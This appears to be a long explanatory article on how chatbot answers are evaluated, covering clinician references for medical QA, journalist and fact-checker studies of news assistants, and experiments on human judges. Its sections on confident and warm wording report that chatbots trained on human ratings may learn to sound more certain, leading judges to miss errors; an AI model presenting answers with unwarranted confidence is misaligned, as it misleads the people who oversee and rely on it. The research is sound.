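Clinician-written references may help AI judges too, though perhaps not much. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) tested AI tools that advise patients on how urgently they need care. For one tool, adding references raised GPT-5.2's average correlation with clinicians from 0.19 to 0.22. This average counts negative correlations as positive, so it may overstate the agreement.

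### Why overlap works better here

Most of these patients' questions have a fairly specific answer in the notes. Any good answer about the antibiotics has to mention pneumonia, and will probably mention the X-ray or the low oxygen, so it will share words with the clinician's answer. Replies on Twitter didn't have to mention anything in particular. The word limit also keeps correct answers from scoring low just for being very long, as happened with ROUGE in the study of hallucination detectors.

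The references were prepared with unusual care. Someone with medical training wrote each one for the exact question and notes that the systems received, and another person checked it. In the DSTC competitions and Wizard of Wikipedia, the references were lines from conversations, and some contained errors or personal remarks.

Ranking whole systems by their averages over 100 answers is also easier than judging individual answers, for which Soni and Demner-Fushman report weaker agreement with the students' judgments. A correlation across 28 systems is much more precise than one across the eight or 12 finalists in DSTC.

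The study varied only the choice of reference. A hospital with broader questions, longer answers or hastily written references would need to check the ranking again with its own human judges.

This check may not require three judges per answer. On whether the systems answered the question, a ranking based on one label per answer had a tau of 0.96 with the ranking based on all three. That figure is inflated because the single label is one of the three. Comparing one student's ranking with that of the other two would be a fairer test. If the result were still close to 0.96, one human reading of each answer would rank systems far better than BERTScore does, with a third of the original labels.

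### A wrong answer with a near-perfect score

The study's title refers to distinguishing good and bad responses, but its correlations are for systems rather than individual responses. The clinician's answer about the antibiotics ends by calling them "necessary". If a system copied this answer and its citations but changed that word to "unnecessary", it would give the family the wrong conclusion. Its citation F1 would still be 1.00, and its word overlap would be 0.98, twice that of the best real answer. BERTScore would probably not fall much either, since the other 63 words are identical.

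Real errors can be nearly as small. In what appears to be the same case, a model correctly linked the antibiotics to pneumonia but attributed the decision to "a chest x-ray that indicated low oxygen levels", which an X-ray can't measure. According to the dataset paper, some answers also cite the right sentence but misreport it, an error that a citation score cannot detect.

Automatic scores catch some bad answers. One of the lowest-scoring answers claimed that the notes gave no specific order for taking the prescribed drugs, although the notes included instructions for gradually reducing a steroid. Soni and Demner-Fushman read the highest- and lowest-scoring answers from one model and found that the scores generally matched quality. But answers with very high or low scores are the easiest cases, and a hospital would also need to know about the many answers in between.

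A highly ranked system isn't necessarily safe, because a ranking only compares systems with each other. Across all 28 systems, a majority of the students found a full, direct answer in only 46% of cases. A hospital could use BERTScore to drop the weakest candidates, but it would still need clinicians to check the remaining systems' answers for dangerous errors.

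## Journalists and fact-checkers grade chatbot answers, 2025 and 2026

The systems that the medical students graded all worked from the same hospital notes. Public chatbots also answer questions about the news, where no single document contains the right answer and that answer can change overnight. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded chatbots' answers to news questions in 14 languages. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. In both studies, people judged the answers directly instead of counting words shared with a reference reply.

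### Thirty questions, 22 broadcasters

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the larger study with the BBC. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. Broadcasters in 18 countries asked each assistant the same 30 core questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They collected the answers in May and June 2025 and graded 2,709 of them.

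The 271 journalists judged five qualities:

- **Accuracy:** Are the facts right, and do direct quotes match their source?
- **Sourcing:** Do the sources that the assistant gives support its claims?
- **Opinion and fact:** Is it clear which statements are opinions, and whose they are?
- **Editorialization:** Does the answer add a point of view that the broadcaster's own reporting doesn't contain?
- **Context:** Does a non-expert get enough information to understand the answer without being misled?

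The sourcing criterion is close to groundedness, since it concerns what the cited pages support. The context criterion covers answers that are literally true but misleading. For example, ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. The source gives both numbers, but researchers had examined only 29 of the 219 events in detail, so the share was 25 of 29.

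Journalists rated each quality as "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". For accuracy, "significant issues" meant errors that could materially mislead the reader, and "some issues" meant minor errors that would not. An answer with no link to a specific page automatically received "significant issues" for sourcing. Journalists graded each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, which avoids the confusion over Thierry Henry's job at Monaco.

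Before grading, the journalists received definitions and examples of each rating. Project teams at each broadcaster then checked that every significant issue had clear evidence and the right category, and a central team made a further check. These checks would have removed many unfair complaints, but the report describes no similar check for errors that a journalist missed, so the published rates may be somewhat too low.

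### Different assistants failed in different ways

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. More than half of the answers with a significant issue (25% of all answers) therefore contained no significant inaccuracy that the journalists noticed.

The table shows the share of each assistant's answers that had significant issues. The last three columns are calculated from the counts in the report's appendix, and the quotes column covers only answers that contained quotes.

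| Assistant | Any quality | Sourcing | Facts | Quotes | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |

Gemini did by far the worst overall but had the fewest significant factual errors. Its rate of these errors was 6 percentage points lower than ChatGPT's, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10. The main text of the report does not show this difference because it combines facts and quotes into one accuracy score. All four assistants fall between 18% and 22% on that score.

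Without Gemini, the share of answers with any significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%, and the share with a significant sourcing issue falls from 31% to 18%.

Some of Gemini's problems may come from how the broadcasters worded their questions. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible." In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited a source in a way that was wrong or impossible to verify, often with a phrase like "according to" and the broadcaster's name. EBU suggests that Gemini may have been following the instruction only in its wording. Most users don't write such instructions. Asking some of the questions without one would have shown how much the instruction affected the answers.

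### The wrong Pope and the satirical source

On 30 May 2025, the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot who the Pope was. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and added that he had died on 21 April. Leo XIV had already succeeded him. ChatGPT and Gemini also named Francis when broadcasters asked them that week. An overlap metric could have missed the error if its reference reply had been written before 21 April, because that reply would have named Francis too.

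Judging the other example takes more specialized knowledge. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini answered that, according to Radio France, Musk allegedly had, and it cited lines from a satirical segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts". Gemini also changed the wording of a quote, and its link led to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. A crowd worker might have noticed the bad link, but a Radio France journalist knew that the segment was satire.

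Significant problems with accuracy and sourcing were common. A significant sourcing issue might be a missing link or a comedian's joke presented as evidence.

The published examples also vary a lot in seriousness. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", while its source suggested a lack of "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE called this "a very relevant nuance", but few readers would consider it as bad as naming a dead pope as the current one. The report prints its examples without their ratings, so it's unclear how evaluators rated this one. It describes outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems but doesn't count it separately.

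A simple program that searched the cited source for the exact words could have checked some of the quotes. Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", but the quote in the BBC article it cited was "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". The search would have caught this misquote, even though it is a fair paraphrase. It would not work for translated quotes, and it would miss a real quote credited to the wrong person.

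### Did the assistants improve?

The BBC had run an earlier round on its own in December 2024, in which 45 of its journalists graded answers to 100 news questions, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. The next table compares that round with the BBC's part of the 2025 study.

| Significant issues, BBC answers only | December 2024 (362 answers) | May–June 2025 (237 answers) |
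|---|---|---|
| Any quality | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |

The overall drop of 14 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 22, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The interval for the improvement in accuracy runs from about −1 to 13, so the assistants may not have become more accurate.

The two rounds also differed in ways that could have helped or hurt the assistants. In 2025 the organizers had to choose the questions further in advance, so fewer concerned developing stories, on which assistants do worse. But the BBC had used paid versions of three assistants in the first round and only free versions in the second.

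### How far to trust the 45%

The organizers hid the assistants' names from the journalists, so dislike of a particular company should not have affected the grades much. However, some assistants have recognizable habits. Copilot's answers tended to be short, and Perplexity often listed many links. The journalists also knew that every answer came from an AI system.

The broadcasters had a stake in the outcome. In their report, they call for more control over how AI companies use their work and ask regulators to consider how easily people can find public broadcasters' news in AI assistants. CBC/Radio-Canada is also suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The criterion on editorialization protects the broadcasters' reputations and applies only to answers that use or mention their content.

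But the same journalists were unusually well qualified, because they could recognize false claims about their own work, as Kyunghyun Cho could when he read a false biography of himself. The broadcasters also helped the assistants by lifting the technical blocks that normally keep AI companies off many of their sites. At least one participant, the American broadcaster NPR, has since published a result favorable to chatbots. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reported that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by other countries, and did so better than search engines.

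Differences between broadcasters are a bigger reason for caution. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. With about 120 answers in each set, results that differed only by chance would usually fall within 9 points of the average. The share with inaccuracies varied even more in relative terms, from 8% to 40%.

Part of this difference could be real. Answers in English were more likely to include at least one link, and Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots, also found weaker results in Hindi and a heavy reliance on English-language sources. But some journalists were probably stricter than others, as EBU acknowledges. EBU's report includes no kappa or other measure of agreement to help separate the two explanations. The German-speaking journalists at ARD, ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF could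 have graded one another's answers, which would have shown how much of the difference in their grades was due to strictness.

The choice of questions also affects the result. The organizers started with real searches by the public and picked 30 that the most broadcasters had covered. They did not consider difficulty or try to trick the assistants. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. The same assistants would have had a much lower headline rate if more of the questions had been like the World Cup one.

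The results describe the assistants of mid-2025 and are a poor guide to those of late 2026. Journalists reported that checking one answer could take several hours, and the report appeared more than four months after the last answer. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, with a basic version of GPT-5.

### The same questions every day

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, covers far fewer questions but follows the answers over time. Its 22 questions range from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers annotated the answers by hand on five criteria:

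- **Factuality:** Are the claims accurate and true to the evidence?
- **Transparency:** Does the chatbot give good sources and admit uncertainty?
- **Timeliness:** Is the information current?
- **Consistency:** Does the chatbot give materially the same answer over time and when the wording of the question changes?
- **Civic responsibility:** Is the answer balanced on questions that matter to democracy, and does it avoid amplifying misinformation?

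The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed changes to a policy or figure. A chatbot could be wrong one day and right the next, though only a handful of answers were clear consistency failures. In one, a model "abandoned a coherent answer altogether".

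Several models also gave one broad answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For example, a chatbot might tell someone in Cardiff the prescription charge for England, although prescriptions are free in Wales. The answer would be grounded if the chatbot found it on an official page for England, and it would be accurate for a user in London, so a judge who lives there might well accept it. Full Fact's annotators found this kind of error because they looked for the missing caveat.

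In an earlier Full Fact trial, reporters asked chatbots about false claims just before publishing fact checks on them, and again afterwards. One claim was that Keir Starmer had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, correctly answered that no ban existed, but invented a remark by Mamdani that the UK had "lost its moral compass". After the fact check appeared, Grok dropped the invented remark but now denied that Mamdani was mayor of New York.

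In other cases the second answer was better. All the models that had mistaken a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window for a real one got it right the second time. But this doesn't prove that the fact check caused the improvement. A chatbot that answers correctly at random half the time will go from wrong to right in one case out of four. Some of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, which is stronger evidence. Daily answers from before and after publication would be stronger still, because they would show how much the chatbot's answers varied anyway.

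### What repetition adds

Two chatbots that answer the same 22 questions every day could each get about four wrong on a typical day. One might always get the same four wrong, while the other gets each question wrong about one day in five, so its errors vary from day to day. A judge who reads only one day's answers can't tell the two chatbots apart.

Asking the second chatbot again tomorrow will probably produce the right answer, but asking the first again won't help. A developer would look for different causes, such as an outdated source for the first chatbot and unstable searches for the second. The first chatbot would get a perfect score for consistency even though its answer is wrong, so measuring consistency can't replace checking the facts.

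Repeated checks also find occasional errors. If a chatbot answers a question wrong on one day in ten, a single check misses the error 90% of the time. A week of daily checks misses it 48% of the time (0.9^7), but ten weeks of them will almost certainly catch it.

More days can't make up for a small set of questions, however. Let Q be the number of questions and D the number of days. Let B be the variance between questions in how often the chatbot is wrong, and W the average variance from day to day within a question. If someone had drawn the questions at random and the days were independent, the standard error of the chatbot's overall error rate would be

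SE = √(B/Q + W/(Q × D))

For the first chatbot, B is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and W is 0. With 22 questions, the standard error is 8.5 percentage points after one day and doesn't change after 70 days. For the second chatbot, B is 0 and W is 0.16, so the standard error falls from 8.5 points after one day to 1.0 after 70 days. Real chatbots are probably somewhere in between. Full Fact's daily answers can therefore show very precisely how a chatbot handles these 22 questions, but they show much less about how it handles other questions.

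The EBU study has a similar limit, since its 2,709 answers cover only 30 questions, repeated across languages and assistants. Full Fact repeated its questions across days. Neither set of figures should be treated as if it came from thousands of unrelated questions.

Days are not really independent either, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot and change many answers at once. Daily records can show when this happened, but judges using them must also decide which changes are faults. If a benefit rises on 1 September, a chatbot that gives the same figure in August and October is consistent but wrong in at least one of those months.

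Hiding the chatbots' names would be less effective here, because anyone who reads answers from the same few chatbots for ten weeks will learn to recognize them. Full Fact also has a stake in the results, since it maintains that chatbots cannot replace fact-checkers. Its mixed verdict makes strong bias less likely. It also published its questions and its own benchmark answers, so readers can challenge the standard as well as the grades.

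### What the companies replied

The broadcasters' report includes no replies from the AI companies. Full Fact did publish replies to its earlier trial, in which it listed 39 major errors over five months. OpenAI said it took the examples seriously, but objected that Full Fact had used the API, which is meant for software developers and differs from the ordinary ChatGPT. It also pointed out that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves.

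Google made a similar objection and added that some of the Gemini models were out of date. It reported that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when its staff entered them. X did not respond about Grok.

These objections have some merit. Full Fact tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro alongside the newer 3.1 Pro, and it acknowledges that it can't tell which version people get in an app. But 3.1 Pro also made several of the listed errors, such as identifying a religious procession in Poland as a protest in Southampton. Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted the company, when Gemini could already find the published fact checks. The complaint about the API would not apply to the broadcasters, who used the same free versions as the public.

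The figure of 39 is not an error rate, because Full Fact chose claims that were false and circulating online, and it doesn't give the total number of answers. It also grouped the errors by claim, with 33 entries from before publication and six from after. One entry covers four models that all misdated the same video of a march, so the number of wrong answers was well above 39.

### How 90% of answers can be flawed

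The broadcasters' grades can support very different headlines, depending on which problems count.

| What counts as a failure | Share of the 2,709 answers |
|---|---|
| Any issue, even a minor one | 81% |
| Any inaccuracy of fact, even a minor one | 48% |
| Any significant issue | 45% |
| A significant sourcing issue | 31% |
| A significant inaccuracy in facts or quotes | 20% |
| A significant inaccuracy in facts | 17% |

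An answer graded on more criteria is more likely to fail at least one. If the five kinds of significant issue had occurred independently, 58% of answers would have had at least one. The actual figure is 45% because the issues tended to occur in the same answers.

In *Introducing NewsBench*, the company Forum AI reports the results of its own benchmark, which tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on 3,136 prompts and produced 12,542 answers. About 90% of answers on the 2026 US midterm elections were flawed, meaning that they contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet.

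Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error. At least 54% of the answers failed only on partisan lean or choice of sources, so "90% flawed" does not mean that nine in ten answers were false.

An accurate answer can easily fail NewsBench because of the source it cites. When asked "What form of government does the United States have?", Claude cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run tabloid, in an answer that may have been correct. The broadcasters were more flexible about sources and accepted that a political one can be appropriate, such as the Kremlin's website for the official Russian view.

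The chatbots' ranking also depends on the criteria, as Gemini's did in the broadcasters' study. ChatGPT was the most accurate in NewsBench, with errors in about 9% of its answers, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. But on foreign policy, 51% of ChatGPT's answers cited a state-controlled outlet, compared with 44% of Grok's. Claude had the best average score for source quality despite its many errors.

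AI judges graded the answers, which Forum AI describes as "expert-judged". Experts including former Cabinet officials and journalists had defined what a good answer was, and the company adjusted the judges until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time. If the other 14% of verdicts had all been false findings of factual error, the judges would have flagged about 14% of a flawless chatbot's answers, but they flagged only 9% of ChatGPT's. Many of the disagreements were therefore probably about neutrality, where opinions differ more, or about errors that the judges missed.

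Narrower tests produce different rates. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims and found that they repeated them more than 28% of the time. It did not measure mistakes on ordinary questions. None of the chatbots in Full Fact's benchmark repeated the central falsehood in the sensitive civic questions, so they did well by the same criterion, though an answer could still be outdated or omit the rules in Scotland.

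ChatGPT's error rate was 20% in the broadcasters' study and 9% in NewsBench a year later. ChatGPT may well have improved, but the two figures don't show by how much, because the studies used different questions, judges and versions of ChatGPT. The broadcasters' 20% also counts only inaccuracies that could materially mislead a reader, while NewsBench's definition of an error seems to include minor ones too. Including minor inaccuracies in the broadcasters' count raises ChatGPT's 2025 figure to 51%.

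## How confident wording affects human judges

Full Fact's annotators are professional fact-checkers, but many of the human labels that researchers use to test metrics come from crowd workers, who may have only a minute or two per reply. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether such workers overlook more factual errors when a reply sounds confident. They report that the workers missed at least 91% of the faulty replies written in a confident style and at least 43% of those written in a cautious style.

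### The same requests in five styles

Hosking and colleagues asked five language models from 2023 to summarize news articles, describe products and explain how to do things. They varied the style of the replies by adding hidden instructions to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain", to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to use simple language, or to use complex language. A fifth set of replies had no added instruction.

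Hesitant replies can also contain errors. A Cohere model was asked how to make sloe gin. In the confident style, it began with "Sure!" and gave a recipe. In the cautious style, it replied that it knew little about sloe gin and explained ordinary gin instead, wrongly adding that distilling removes the alcohol and leaves the flavors.

Crowd workers marked 1,500 replies for seven kinds of error, including factual errors. A second group rated overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex the wording was. Hosking and colleagues then labelled 300 of the replies themselves to estimate the true error rates. They call these labels "expert", but their expertise is in language models, not in subjects such as gin or product specifications.

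The table leaves out replies in which the model refused to answer. The counts in the third column were calculated from the published percentages. The last column assumes that every error the workers marked was real, so the true shares may be higher.

| Style | Workers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error | Faulty replies that workers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% (6 of 48) | at least 43% |
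| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% (12 of 59) | at least 79% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% (14 of 57) | at least 91% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% (15 of 60) | at least 80% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% (11 of 59) | at least 76% |

As the wording grew more confident, the workers found fewer errors and the researchers found more. Complex language made little difference to how many errors the workers found.

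The researchers labeled few replies, so some of these figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate in confident replies is about 15% to 37%, but even if the true rate were 15%, the workers would have missed about 85% of the faulty ones. The 43% for cautious replies is much less certain because it is based on six errors. The gap between the two groups of judges was 17 percentage points wider for confident replies than for cautious ones, with an interval of roughly 2 to 32 points.

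The instructions also changed what the models wrote. Cautious replies tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, so the workers were judging different claims as well as different tones. The researchers knew what they were testing and could probably recognize the styles, so they may have checked the confident replies more closely.

### Under three minutes for two replies

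Workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of replies, and their median pay was over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker had less than three minutes to read the request and both replies and check each reply for seven kinds of error, though this estimate is rough because the median covers all the tasks in the study.

If looking up a false claim always exposes it, the workers looked up the false claims in at most about 9% of the faulty confident replies. They had to judge the rest by what they already knew and how the replies sounded. If the museum's chatbot had answered "It might be ten, but I'm not sure", it would have been just as wrong, but its stated doubt would have given people a clear reason to check.

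Hosking and colleagues did not record who searched, so this explanation is an inference, but an earlier experiment in the same paper supports it. Workers who saw a reply to a different request marked more factual errors in it, although an off-topic statement can still be true and the instructions had told them to judge relevance and accuracy separately. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers form a general impression of a reply and let it influence every other judgment.

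Agreement between workers would not have revealed the problem. The paper describes their agreement on factual errors as good, at 0.64 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. A metric that caught an error the workers missed would disagree with the human labels, and so would look worse than a metric that also missed it.

Responses with more confident wording also tended to get higher ratings for overall quality (a Pearson correlation of 0.68). Training chatbots on such ratings may teach them to sound more certain. Llama 2, which Meta trained this way, was more assertive than Cohere's larger model at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the two models also differ in other ways.

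### Ordinary users and a talkative health assistant

Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom is not told to look for errors or paid to find them. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar studied how such users respond to false information, in an experiment with 477 people who thought they were testing a new health assistant. The assistant claimed, among other things, that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to a Penn State announcement, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

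A Russian news report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), adds that the participants were American adults aged 18 to 77 and the conversation followed a script. Only the talkative version of the assistant greeted the user, made small talk, referred back to earlier details and displayed its replies letter by letter.

Liao and Sundar tested each version under four verification conditions, which gave eight groups of about 60 people. Some participants had no way to check the information, some saw a verification cue they could not act on, some had to click a button to check, and some could choose whether to click.

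People put more trust in what the talkative assistant told them. Liao and Sundar trace this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of human judgment. They report that the talkative style made the assistant seem less like a machine, but not more accurate or objective.

The cue alone hardly changed trust. People who checked found the information less credible, but only 61 of the 122 who could choose whether to check did so. The abstract and Penn State's announcement give no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much the talkative style raised trust.

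All the health claims were false, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. A fairer test would include true claims, to find out whether checking helps people tell true claims from false ones.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, did include both. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them correctly. For roughly half the participants, the chatbot had a warm tone, opening with "Amazing question!", using emojis and offering to explore the topic further. The warm answers were rewrites of the neutral ones, so unlike in the 2023 experiment, only the tone changed and not the claims.

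When the chatbot was wrong, the warm tone about doubled the odds that a participant chose its answer (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.9). A participant who would otherwise have agreed half the time would agree about two thirds of the time. But it did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers. Each question had three wrong options, so a participant who rejected the chatbot's answer could easily pick another wrong one.

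When the chatbot was right, the odds of agreement rose almost as much, by a factor of 1.9, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Warmth is different from confidence, so this experiment doesn't directly confirm the result of Hosking and colleagues, but in both studies the style of an answer affected whether people accepted it.

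### Asking people to search

Yazan and colleagues placed a web search button beside each question and tracked which pages people opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted a non-AI source for all six questions and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult one. Hardly anyone followed the chatbot's own links, which accounted for only 1% of visits to non-AI sources. Links can therefore make a reply look well supported even when nobody opens them.

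Requiring everyone to search would solve that problem, but searching doesn't always lead to the right answer. In this experiment, visits to ordinary websites did not predict correct answers, while visits to other AI tools did. This is partly because the researchers took the wrong options from misleading search results. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which is a genus of insects, not a single animal.

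Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading news articles as true. A judge who searches for the wording of a false claim may find other pages that repeat it.

A general warning takes less effort than a search, but the evidence that it works is poor. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment in which an AI label on a nutrition text barely affected ratings. Only about 42% of those who read the labelled text reported that it mentioned a source. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang tested 433 people and found that an AI label did the opposite of what a warning should do, making correct science texts less credible and false ones more credible.

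### Showing the evidence

Judges can avoid a poor search if someone gives them the right passage. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check answers that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. For one article, the correct finding was that feeding predators had cut nest losses from 53% to 22%, and the false one was that breeding success had risen by 35%. One group had the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third read an AI explanation of the answer.

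People given three paragraphs were about as accurate as those given the full article, and faster. People given the AI explanation were also fast, but they accepted more answers and missed more errors. The comparison was somewhat unfair to explanations, because the researchers had told the AI to justify every answer, even the false ones. For complicated answers, the full article may still be best, since three paragraphs can leave out something important.

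*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared retrieved passages with ChatGPT's explanations and found that people relied too much on explanations that were convincing but wrong. Explanations can help if they point to something the reader can check. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people answering questions with AI help, explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. The AI's stated confidence had little influence on whether people changed their answers.

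The most detailed test is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). It used 1,918 sentences from real replies by the chatbot Gemini that careful human raters had already labelled. An AI rater and 475 crowd workers judged the sentences again. The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web and repeated its rating 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the same verdict.

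| Who judged the sentences | Matched the careful labels |
|---|---|
| One crowd worker | 75.1% |
| Majority of the crowd workers | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people judging its 280 least certain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and evidence | 91.3% |

People could add to the AI's judgments because they made different mistakes. On the 280 least certain sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority judgment was right 71.3% of the time. If the last row covers the same 280 sentences, the evidence must have raised people's accuracy to about 85%.

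Showing people only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people follow it too readily. The AI rater chose the evidence, so it could presumably still mislead people by missing a good source.

These percentages don't show how many false sentences people missed, because they combine errors on true and false sentences. The study also counted "unsupported" and "disputed" sentences as inaccurate, so it measured a mixture of factual accuracy and groundedness.

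The people who most need evidence may benefit least from it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). The relationship is weak, with trust accounting for about 8% of the variation, but it matches the pattern among the users Yazan and colleagues tracked.

### Narrower questions and better judges

Asking judges about facts separately from overall quality is a sensible first step. Hosking and colleagues used the error labels to predict quality ratings given by a different group of workers, and found that refusing to answer lowered ratings most, while factual errors lowered them much less. But the workers who missed most of the errors in confident replies were already answering a separate question about facts, so judges also need a way to check the facts.

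Splitting a reply into smaller parts gives judges more time for each. The workers in the Google DeepMind study spent about 2.4 minutes on each sentence, while those in the 2023 study had under three minutes for two whole replies. Jain and colleagues chose single sentences because good labels were easier to collect that way, but they did not compare sentences with whole replies. The clearest evidence for splitting comes from the experiment by Gharsallah and colleagues, which tested automatic methods rather than people.

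Using several judges helps somewhat. In the Google DeepMind study, the majority vote was 5.5 points more accurate than a single worker. But a vote can't correct a mistake that most judges share, such as trusting a confident tone.

Experts are more likely to recognize a false claim without looking it up, but feeling like an expert is not enough. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who considered themselves more familiar with the topic gave fewer correct answers when the chatbot was wrong. Participants who knew more about chatbots and AI gave more correct answers.

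Crowd workers can also judge consistently if they have training and a source to consult, as those who labelled the Wizard of Wikipedia replies did. But comparing a reply with a short text is easier than finding out whether the reply is true.

As the workers in the Google DeepMind study gained experience, search results and quotations stopped improving their accuracy, and help that included the AI's opinion made them less accurate. A team that gives its judges this kind of help would need to keep comparing them with judges who work without it.
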